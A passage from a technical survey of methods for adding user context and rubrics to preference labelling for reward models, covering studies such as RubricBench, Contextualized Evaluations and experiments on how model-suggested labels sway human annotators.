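Gains on real preferences were smaller. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a criterion for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which users had voted on before any context was added. Agreement with the users rose from 77.2% to 78.1% for the fine-tuned model and from 72.0% to 77.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that information explaining a user's request consistently helped safety judges on one data set but had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant information did most of the judges little harm.

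A selector may reach the right answer without using the context, so a higher agreement rate is not proof that it did. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more direct test for reward models that receive a user's past choices. The test reverses the labels on some of those choices without changing any text. It keeps only the cases in which the reversal implies, under the data set's rules, that the user would now prefer the other response. A reward model that was right before the reversal and does not change its answer has failed to follow the user's history.

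### A profile instead of a story

Writing a new scenario for every prompt takes a lot of work, but one description of a user might work for many prompts. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 20 user profiles. They discarded four because GPT-4 Turbo's choices under them changed too often when the responses swapped places, and kept five clearly different profiles from the rest. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the test set as each of the five users would.

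In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each user from only a few of their choices, and the fine-tuned 7B model used it to predict the user's choices on the test set. Accuracy averaged over the five users was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 69.6% from 8 and 76.2% from 32. The original profile gave 80.3%, so 32 choices recovered about 85% of its benefit. Pitis and colleagues put the useful range at 16 to 32 choices. The gain varied widely between users. Accuracy rose from 31% to 76% for a user who liked story-like answers, but only from 53% to 61% for one who cared about practicality and cost.

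These users were simulations that the researchers had selected for consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days, so 32 choices from a real person would be much noisier.

A long profile can also make a comparison harder to judge. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six judges and reward models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a simulated user's full profile, with about 200 value statements drawn from real survey answers and four style preferences. The best models picked the right response less than 75% of the time, against more than 99% when they saw only the statements relevant to the question. The second figure is high partly because the study kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with the relevant statements. Even so, the comparisons became much harder once the relevant facts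 sat among some 200 others. A proposer could find the two or three facts in a profile that bear on the request and pass on only those.

### Context as questions and answers

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, write context as follow-up questions with answers. To the query "Is coffee good for you?" they might add the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". They began with 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labelled whether a query needed more context and, if it did, wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers. All three labelled 1,881 queries as needing context. For each of these, the researchers randomly chose one model's set of questions and kept those that all three models marked as important, which left about nine per query.

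They then recruited 251 people to check the material for 154 of the queries, with three people per query. By majority vote, about 76% of the questions were important, and about 90% of the answer sets were realistic, 80% were diverse and 75% were complete. Completeness is the counterpart of coverage. For roughly a quarter of the questions, people thought the listed answers left out too many possible ones, and the labels can't represent a user whose answer is missing.

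GPT-4o made a single context by choosing one answer to each question so that the answers fitted together. Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the responding models nor the judges saw the context; in the second, only the judges saw it; in the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair and condition, and five language models judged the full set. They measured agreement as the share of judgements that matched the majority. This measure is generous, because it can't fall below 67% when three judges choose between A and B.

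When only the judges saw the context, agreement among the model judges rose by 8 to 11 points, from starting levels of 64–73%. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, from starting levels of 66–71%, but none of these human increases was statistically significant. When the responding models also saw the context, one of the three human increases was significant. Part of the human gain may come from the procedure rather than the context, because people in these conditions checked each response against every follow-up answer, much as they would with a rubric, before giving an overall preference. The share of judges' reasons that concerned surface features such as style fell by 5 to 7 points.

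Context also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model won; the rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Judges only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Judges and responding models | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

The middle row matches the task of labelling existing preference pairs, where the responses are already written. In that row, the majority of model judges switched sides and people did not. The same happened with the other two pairs of models, though for one of them the model judges started from a virtual tie. People probably preferred GPT-4o in the last row because it had made better use of the context. The model judges may have been quicker to see what the context implied, or they may have counted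 satisfied conditions and ignored everything else. Malaviya and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, which fits the drop in the model judges' ties from 8% to almost nothing for this pair.

People can reverse their rankings of the same texts when asked a narrower question. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, by Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), hired annotators ranked three models' summaries of 100 news articles. StableLM, an open model, beat the older FlanT5 on 54% of the articles overall but on only 47% when the annotators imagined that they were monitoring the news for important world events. A seven-point change on 100 articles could be noise. The second reversal was too large to be noise, since StableLM beat GPT-4 on 21% of the articles overall but on 76% when the annotators were asked which summary best captured the main details. But that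 question specifies a criterion and not the reader's purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about context than about criteria.

### Who should choose the context

The person who sent a prompt knows its purpose and can explain it if asked a follow-up question. With old data, that person usually can't be reached, so the purpose has to be guessed. *Contextualized Evaluations* used GPT-4o to guess it. This did no harm because the aim was to see how context affects judgement, and the context only had to fit a plausible user. But a reward model trained on labels made this way would learn to serve the kinds of users GPT-4o tends to generate.

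Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers, written without any context, suited different groups. The evidence is tentative, but the answers appeared to suit people with a basic knowledge of the topic, Western backgrounds and middle to high incomes better than others. Human ratings on a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

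A proposer that offers only the typical user can get the label right and still lose information. In the 80/20 example, considering only the nutrition class gives the correct label, A, but raises the margin from 0.4 to 1, and the data no longer show that one asker in five would be better served by B. In the 65/35 example, the same shortcut gives A even though the average favours B. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant trained on a large population of simulated people. Participants in its user study preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. The paper concludes that a simulated population can show which dimensions people differ on, but not which way a particular person leans. On this view, a strong model should write the questions and the range of answers, but the answers, or at least their frequencies, should come from users.

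Pitis and colleagues go further and suggest that annotators might specify contexts instead of ranking responses, since a model could learn from those contexts to infer the purpose of new prompts. They expect this to need less data, because a prompt probably has fewer plausible contexts than possible responses. They did not test the idea with human annotators. Developers can reasonably make some of these choices too. For example, a company that runs a service for doctors already knows part of the context and can state it once for every prompt.

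### Context written to fit a response

When the context is proposed matters as much as who proposes it, because a model that has seen both responses can invent a believable person who prefers either one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed models a prompt and two responses and asked them to describe a user who would prefer a specified one. GPT-4o then read each description and chose the response that user would prefer. It chose the intended response 91% of the time for descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, and the rate was only about six points lower when the original labellers had rejected that response. Three doctoral students rated 80 of the descriptions and mostly found the users plausible, whichever response they preferred, though they thought users who preferred the rejected response were somewhat less common.

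This is useful for finding out whether a pair depends on context, but dangerous for labelling. Suppose the proposer already leans towards response A and writes a context in which the user is a student who needs nutritional facts. A selector that follows this context will choose A, and the record will look as if the proposer and selector had agreed independently.

The Chatbot Arena experiment shows how much a leak of this kind can add. For the results given above, GPT-4 Turbo saw both responses, decided which was better, and wrote a criterion that would easily lead another judge to the same decision. The selector was therefore receiving GPT-4 Turbo's verdict through the criterion, yet the fine-tuned model gained only about one point. In a second version, GPT-4 Turbo also knew which response the user had chosen. The fine-tuned model's agreement with users rose to 90.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo's own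 rose from 77.1% to 85.8%. Pitis and colleagues disclose that these criteria were written with privileged information. A developer who wrote contexts from finished labels and then tested the selector on the same labels would get a similarly high figure, which would not show how well the selector works.

The simplest protection is to have the proposer write the context from the prompt alone, as was done for the follow-up questions in *Contextualized Evaluations*. Some contexts will then be irrelevant to the choice, such as the asker's budget when the responses differ only in tone. Balepur and colleagues recognised that descriptions written from a test pair would leak information about that pair, so for part of their testing they used a description from the most similar prompt in the training data. A proposer could also describe, for each response, a user who would prefer it. A person could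 then judge which kind of user is more common, or this could be estimated from data about real users.

### When a known preference does not apply

Some context is true and on topic but still should not decide the answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In one pair, a user who thinks only mouth-numbing food is worth ordering asks what to order at a noodle place. That preference should guide the answer if the user is eating alone, but not if they are sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and other models screened them.

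Eight models from 2026 were given the preference along with 15 other remembered facts and chose one of four replies. One reply followed the preference, two set it aside and one was off the subject. A model succeeded on a pair if it followed the preference where it fitted and set it aside where it did not. Random choice would succeed on 12.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 did best with 66.4%, GPT-6 Astra reached 57.9%, and Grok 4.6 came last with 23.6%.

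When the models wrote their own answers, success fell to between 4% and 18%, and they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures need more caution because an automatic scorer produced them and no person checked its scores. In one case scored as a failure, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn, buy food and get coffee somewhere else, which many people would consider good advice.

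Choosing among fixed replies is closer to a selector's job, but the labels for these choices are also imperfect. After the researchers rewrote situations in 107 of 200 pairs, two annotators reviewed all 200 without seeing the intended labels. Both annotators supported the intended direction for 90% of the pairs and the opposite direction for 8%. However, both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations written for it, so some of the models' failures are probably reasonable choices.

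Telling the models explicitly that a preference can be true without being applicable reduced misuse of the preference, but also reduced its correct use. Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%, and followed it where it should have in 67.6% of cases instead of 76.4%. Lu and colleagues also tried a classifier that labelled relevance and applicability separately. It labelled the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. It labelled the preference applicable in 88% of the situations where it fitted and in 25% of those where it did not. A proposer that passes on everything relevant to a request would therefore pass on the love of spicy food in both noodle situations, and the selector would have to take the hiccups into account.

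## Proposing criteria and rubrics for the judgement

A selector that knows who is asking and why still has to work out what a good response would contain. A proposer can do this too, by writing a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a single requirement. Most of the methods below use atomic rubrics, which make it easy to see which requirement a response failed.

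### From criteria to a label

The proposer first writes criteria that can each stand alone. The selector then checks both responses against every criterion, and a formula combines the results. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for wording the criteria: each should have a clear condition for passing, test only one requirement and make sense without the others. "Has five paragraphs and cites sources" breaks the second rule because a response can meet one requirement and not the other.

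*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of criteria reverses the label. A user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Response A asks for the interest rate, while Response B assumes 3% and calculates a total. The rate makes a large difference, since with yearly compounding a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%.

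The first three criteria in the table come from the human rubric. The last two restate in plain words what the judge rewarded when it used a model's rubric.

| Criterion | Origin | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the rate and compounding frequency are missing | person | yes | no |
| Gives no specific figure based on guessed values | person | yes | no |
| Asks the user for the missing information | person | yes | no |
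| Gives a figure | model | no | yes |
| Gets the arithmetic right for the rate it uses | model | no | yes |

A wins on the human criteria and B wins on the model's. A developer who used all five would have to combine them, usually with this formula:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

With equal weights, A scores 3/5 = 0.60 and B scores 2/5 = 0.40, so the label is A. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If the proposer marked the three human criteria as major and the other two as critical, A would score 9/19 = 0.47 and B would score 10/19 = 0.53. The label would change to B even though every yes-or-no answer stayed the same. The human rubric is also debatable, since some users would prefer an estimate that states the assumed rate over a question.

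A total score can also hide a failure to meet an essential requirement. In another RubricBench case, the request was for a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both responses failed this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use a program to check requirements such as a word limit, and a failed check can rule a response out. For everything else, their judge compares the two responses directly on each criterion and gives a value v from −2 (A is much worse) to 2 (A is much better). The overall result is a weighted average:

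s = Σ w(k) v(k) / Σ w(k), summing over the criteria k

If A is much better on a criterion with weight 5 and slightly worse on one with weight 3, s is (10 − 3) / 8 = 0.875, which favours A. Direct comparison helps when both responses pass a criterion but one does so more convincingly.

### What the proposer sees

A proposer that sees only the prompt can't tailor its criteria to one of the responses. It can still build in its own assumptions about what the user wants, as the savings example shows. Its criteria may also fail to distinguish between the responses. For example, both pizza responses fail "has five paragraphs" and pass "argues in favour of pineapple".

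Criteria based on the differences between the responses avoid that problem. In Jia and colleagues' OpenRS, the model first lists the main differences and then writes weighted criteria about them. But by then the model has read both responses and may already favour one. It can then choose criteria and weights that favour that response, much as a proposer can invent a user to suit a response.

Jia and colleagues keep human verdicts out of this step. They used about 2,000 human-labelled pairs to improve the general instructions for writing criteria, and the model that edited those instructions received only the rate at which the resulting labels matched the human ones. They report that OpenRS beat open reward models and trained judges on four benchmarks.

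The third option is to start from pairs whose winner is known and ask how the preferred response differs from the rejected one. If the selector will judge the same pair, the criterion reveals the answer, as happened when GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for Chatbot Arena pairs after seeing the users' votes. Criteria drawn from other pairs can't reveal the answer to the new one, but they can reflect the habits of the people who labelled those pairs. For example, if the labellers tended to pick the longer response, "covers the topic in detail" would look like a good criterion whether or not detail was useful.

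### RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues published RubricBench in March 2026 to measure how far criteria written by models fall short of those written by people. It contains 1,147 pairs from existing preference collections, mostly chat, coding and science questions. They kept only difficult pairs, which had to meet at least one of three conditions: the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; the rejected response looked better on the surface; or the reasoning contained faults that were not visible in the final answer. A rejected response counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident.

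Nine experts wrote the human rubrics from the requests, without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics and removed criteria that were subjective or that the two annotators did not agree on. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes-or-no questions. Some questions covered needs that the user had not stated but the annotators inferred, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

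Each judge then labelled the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of labels that agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
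| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

In the second condition, the same model wrote and applied the criteria, so the third condition changes only the source of the criteria. This change raised accuracy by about 27 points for most judges, weak or strong. These models seem to have been able to apply good criteria but not write them.

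People also judged less accurately with a model's criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Gemini itself scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. Zhang and colleagues did not test people without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's criteria made people less accurate or merely failed to help.

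The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25% of pairs with its own criteria and 91% with the human ones. Its criteria tended to require the response to do what the user requested, so a correct refusal failed. A similar error occurred on a request for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the response to admit that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and code that handled literally "all cases", so the judge using it rejected the honest response.

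Extra computation did not help the models. When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics per request instead of four, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it generated. With repeated revision, Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. But two randomly chosen human criteria raised its accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

### Comparing two rubrics

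Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that match at least one of the model's criteria. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion. Structural F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − hallucination rate) / (recall + 1 − hallucination rate)

Suppose a person wrote five criteria and a model wrote six. Three of the model's criteria match human ones, but two of those three say the same thing, so only two human criteria are matched and recall is 2/5 = 0.4. The model's other three criteria match nothing, so the hallucination rate is 3/6 = 0.5. Precision is also 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

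Five existing methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval recovered the largest share. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

"Hallucination" is a harsh name because the rate also counts reasonable criteria. A match requires two criteria to accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a sensible criterion counts as a hallucination if it is slightly broader than the human one or if the annotators didn't think of it. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 18% of the models' criteria and 10% of the human ones, so most of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable. The matching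 is also imperfect, since the model that did it agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200.

F1 is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels. RocketEval had an F1 of 38 and Auto-Rubric 28, yet Gemini 3 Flash was right on about 57% of pairs with either method. This makes sense because all criteria count equally towards F1, but a single criterion can decide the label for a pair. Missing a human criterion is also less harmful than omitting the correct label from a candidate set, since the selector can still reach the right answer without that criterion.

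### How far the gap extends to ordinary data

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than random guessing on RubricBench when they judged without a rubric. Many of the pairs were included because the worse response looks better, so a judge that relies on appearances will often be wrong. Appearance and quality agree more often on ordinary pairs, so this result doesn't show that the models are worse than chance at judging responses in general.

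Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on both kinds of data in *Support Vector Rubrics*. The figure for ordinary data is an average over the parts of three widely used reward model benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| GPT-OSS-120B | RubricBench | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| Own rubric | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| Human rubric | 83.1 | not measured |

Writing its own criteria helped the judge slightly on the misleading pairs but lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points on the ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the criteria replaced an overall impression that was already good. A gap of 27 points is impossible for this judge on the ordinary benchmarks, because its accuracy with its own rubric was already 78.5%.

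The gap on hard pairs does hold up, however, as Sun and colleagues independently measured it at 24.1 points. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did not write noticeably better criteria, scoring 60.3% on RubricBench with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none. Developers would therefore benefit from comparing any rubric with judging without one on a sample of their own pairs, and perhaps from using rubrics only for pairs where appearances are likely to mislead.

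### Attempts to close the gap

Three methods try to improve model-written criteria, and they differ in how much human input they use. Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, uses no human preferences or rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a request. To choose one, Rubricon uses sample responses from a strong model (GPT-5.1 itself) and a weak one (Llama 3.1 8B). It keeps the draft whose criteria the strong model's responses pass more often, on average, than the weak model's.

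Rubricon then looks for missing criteria, partly by having the model write a bad response that might still satisfy the rubric. A reviewer that has not seen the rubric lists the response's faults, and the model turns any fault the rubric missed into a new criterion. Finally, the method removes criteria that the weak model's responses pass clearly more often than the strong model's, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. A criterion may still survive because it describes the strong model's style rather than quality.

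On RubricBench, Rubricon was right 59.8% of the time and the next-best method 59.3%, with a standard error of 1.9 points on each figure, so there was no real difference between them. These figures leave out pairs whose two scores were within 0.10 of each other, which makes them hard to compare with other RubricBench results. Rubricon did better on four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, where Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight models under the expert rubric and under the generated one. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings) averaged 0.359 for Rubricon's first drafts and 0.428 after two rounds of refinement, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method.

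For each new health question, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) finds the 20 most similar questions in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, and shows their rubrics to Qwen3-14B before it proposes its own. One test question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The model wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and safety when it had no examples, but seeing them led it to add practical criteria such as preparing for transport and coordinating with local emergency services.

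When shown these examples, the model missed 41% of the human criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of its own criteria matched no human criterion, also down from 56%. The matching rule differs from RubricBench's. The rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.466, so the similarity of the prompts mattered. However, the new rubrics were more repetitive. For example, one criterion might reward advice to transfer the patient while another penalised leaving it out, counting the same point twice.

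Sun and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, learns from pairs with known winners. They took about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and had GPT-OSS-120B propose criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network learned to select criteria from the prompt alone, and each criterion also received a learned weight. The margin in favour of A is

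F = Σ α(i) w(i) z(i), summing over the selected criteria i

Here α(i) is how relevant criterion i is to the prompt and w(i) is its general importance. The judge's comparison z(i) starts at 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then gains 0.25 if A is better on that criterion or loses 0.25 if B is. Suppose three criteria have combined weights α × w of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only A passes the first, while both responses pass the other two, with B slightly better on the second and A slightly better on the third. Then F = 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the label is A.

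After each round of training, the method concentrates on pairs that it still gets wrong or gets right only by a narrow margin. It has a model write plausible but inferior responses to the same prompts, then looks for criteria that would show why they are worse. The method's name comes from support vector machines, in which the cases nearest the boundary between two classes determine where that boundary lies.

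With six criteria per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below its result with human rubrics. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77% and 82%. On the ordinary benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, about the same as using no rubric, whereas the judge's own criteria had lowered the average.

The next table shows how much of the gap each method closed. For the two correlations, the target is a perfect match with the human ranking, which even a second expert's rubric would probably not achieve.

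| Method | Test | Start | Result | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | Four expert benchmarks, rank correlation | 0.359 | 0.428 | 1 | 11% |
| RubricRAG | 300 HealthBench questions, rank correlation | 0.426 | 0.545 | 1 | 21% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | RubricBench, accuracy | 59.0% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 99% |

The last result is impressive, but it does not show that a model can write criteria as well as people can. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%, only about five points above the judge's own rubrics. They attribute the method's advantage mainly to the quality of its criteria, but this test suggests that the learned weights, which come from tens of thousands of human choices, matter at least as much.

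The method and the human rubrics had almost the same accuracy but got different pairs right. On about 13% of the pairs, the method was right and the human rubrics were wrong, and the reverse was true on about another 13%. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The human rubric required the revised text, while the learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions. The method was also weak on safety. It scored 83.8% on RubricBench's safety pairs, against 92.5% with human rubrics, and did worse than judging without a rubric on the safety parts of two ordinary benchmarks.

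HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test data, but the remaining examples still reflect the shared tastes of the people who labelled HelpSteer3, so the method may do less well on preferences from a different group.

The results suggest that information from people improves the criteria most. Two human criteria helped more on RubricBench than any amount of extra generation. A developer who has a few thousand reliable labels can use them to choose and weight criteria, and one who has expert rubrics for similar prompts can show them to the proposer. Tkachenko and colleagues, whose method produces rubrics, recommend that experts always review and improve them.

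### Whether the criterion decided the pair

A judge can be given a criterion and still choose a response for another reason. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to cite primary sources, and the preferred response in a pair does so but is also clearer and longer. The label doesn't show which of these qualities the model should learn. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing a judge that sees the criterion with one that doesn't.

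DeepSeek-V3.2 writes requests for which the criterion might matter, and several models supply 20 responses to each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then gives every response two separate scores from 1 to 10. The informed score measures how well the response meets the criterion. The blind score measures its overall quality, with no mention of the criterion.

The first check is whether the criterion matters for the request at all. The method separates responses with informed scores above 7 from those below 7 and compares the blind scores of the two groups:

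d = (mean blind score of those that meet it − mean blind score of those that do not) / pooled standard deviation

If the means are 7.4 and 6.4 and the standard deviation is 1.25, d is 0.8. The method keeps requests with d between 0.5 and 2.0. A request for a poem would probably fall below 0.5, because citing primary sources does not make a poem better. The upper limit removes requests where the difference in quality is too obvious to be informative, or where d is inflated because the scores hardly vary.

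The second check applies to each pair. Let ΔA be the difference between the two informed scores and ΔB the difference between the two blind scores. The preferred response must be ahead on both. The attribution ratio is then

AR = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB)

Suppose the informed scores are 9 and 4 and the blind scores are 8 and 5. The differences are 5 and 3, so AR is 5/5 = 1 and the method keeps the pair. In another pair, the informed scores are 8 and 6 and the blind scores are 9 and 4. AR is then 2/5 = 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6, so the method drops the pair. The responses differ much more in overall quality than in how well they meet the criterion, so something other than the criterion probably separates them.

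The ratio can only show that the overall difference is too large for the criterion to explain. A high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion decided the pair. In the first example, the blind judge might have preferred the response entirely for its clarity, and AR would still be 1. Wang and colleagues use the ratio to rank pairs, not as the proportion of the preference that the criterion caused.

To check an existing pair, a developer could have the selector judge it once with the criterion and once without. If the selector gives stable answers when nothing changes, a different label would show that the criterion made the difference. The same label would be harder to interpret, because the selector may have applied the criterion without being told to. Changing one feature of a response while holding everything else fixed would be a more convincing test, but this is difficult in practice. Wang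 and colleagues cite an earlier method based on minimal edits in which the intended and actual differences overlapped by only 43%.

The two checks seem to improve training data. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of their pairs and tested it on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions. Its score rose from 25.7% to 35.0%, compared with 32.3% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. It reached 31.3% without the attribution ratio and 28.7% without either check. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

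Both scores also came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which may favour the same things with or without the criterion. Three other models gave similar rankings when they replaced the blind judge, but that test covered only 50 pairs. The checks also required 5.38 million judgements to obtain 2,000 medical pairs, or about 2,700 for each pair kept, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

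## What to show human labellers, and which comparisons to send them

Most of the selectors so far have been models. When the selector is a person, the developer also has to decide what to show them and which items are worth their time. A suggested label may save the person effort, but it may also change their answer. This anchoring becomes over-reliance when people follow wrong suggestions so often that they do worse than they would alone. Researchers need correct answers to measure over-reliance, and subjective questions may not have any.

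### Suggested labels on a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and chose the theme labels that applied. Two hundred excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Another 200 came from discussions held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election, with 41 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

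A control group on each data set saw no suggestions. On the New York excerpts, three other groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4 (November 2023 version). The first group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and the second saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI". For the third group, the suggested labels were already highlighted among the answer options. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts. People in every group could choose any label, whether or not it was suggested.

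The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that the crowd also gave. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Labellers who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 81–87 |
| 4 of 5 | 24 | 56–65 |
| 5 of 5 | 8 | 28–38 |

Without suggestions, the majority of labellers left out 60% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. With them, the majority accepted at least two-thirds of those same labels. Highlighting raised full agreement the most, from 8% to 38%. Llama's suggestions had less influence, with a majority overlap of 65%.

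People took longer to label with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per New York excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without help. Part of the increase came from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which only the assisted groups answered. The seven ordinary questions took about 8 seconds each, so an eighth question of the same length would explain about two-thirds of the increase for the highlighted labels, but only a third of it for the text versions.

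Assisted labellers on the New York excerpts also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Labellers got about 12% of the built-in comprehension checks wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. However, nearly everyone had agreed beforehand on the labels used in these checks, so the checks could only test whether people were still reading.

The experiment had no expert labels to show which group was right, so the shift towards GPT-4 was not necessarily an error. People choosing from 20 labels may overlook some that fit, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, gives the example of an Italian speaker who remarks, "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The human labellers missed this as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but a model identified it.

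It is also unclear what a suggested label would distort when the task is to give a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from cues in the situation. If so, a suggested label is one more cue, and someone who chooses response A for the pizza prompt after seeing "A is better" may have had no earlier opinion to distort.

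The shift still matters, because labels that follow the model are no longer independent evidence about what people think. It can also change researchers' conclusions. A majority of the unassisted labellers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions. A majority of those who saw the plain-text suggestions applied it to 19, which tied it for second.

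### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Testing a model against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions is circular. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which here combines the share of its labels that match the reference with the share of reference labels that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked without suggestions and 0.79 against those of people who saw its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. On one label, about health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

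The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose a judge's labels match independent human labels on 60 of 100 pairs. The developer then shows the judge's choices to a new group of labellers, who keep the 60 matches and switch to the judge's answer on half of the other 40. Measured agreement rises to 80%. In general, if a is the independent agreement rate and s is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the suggestion,

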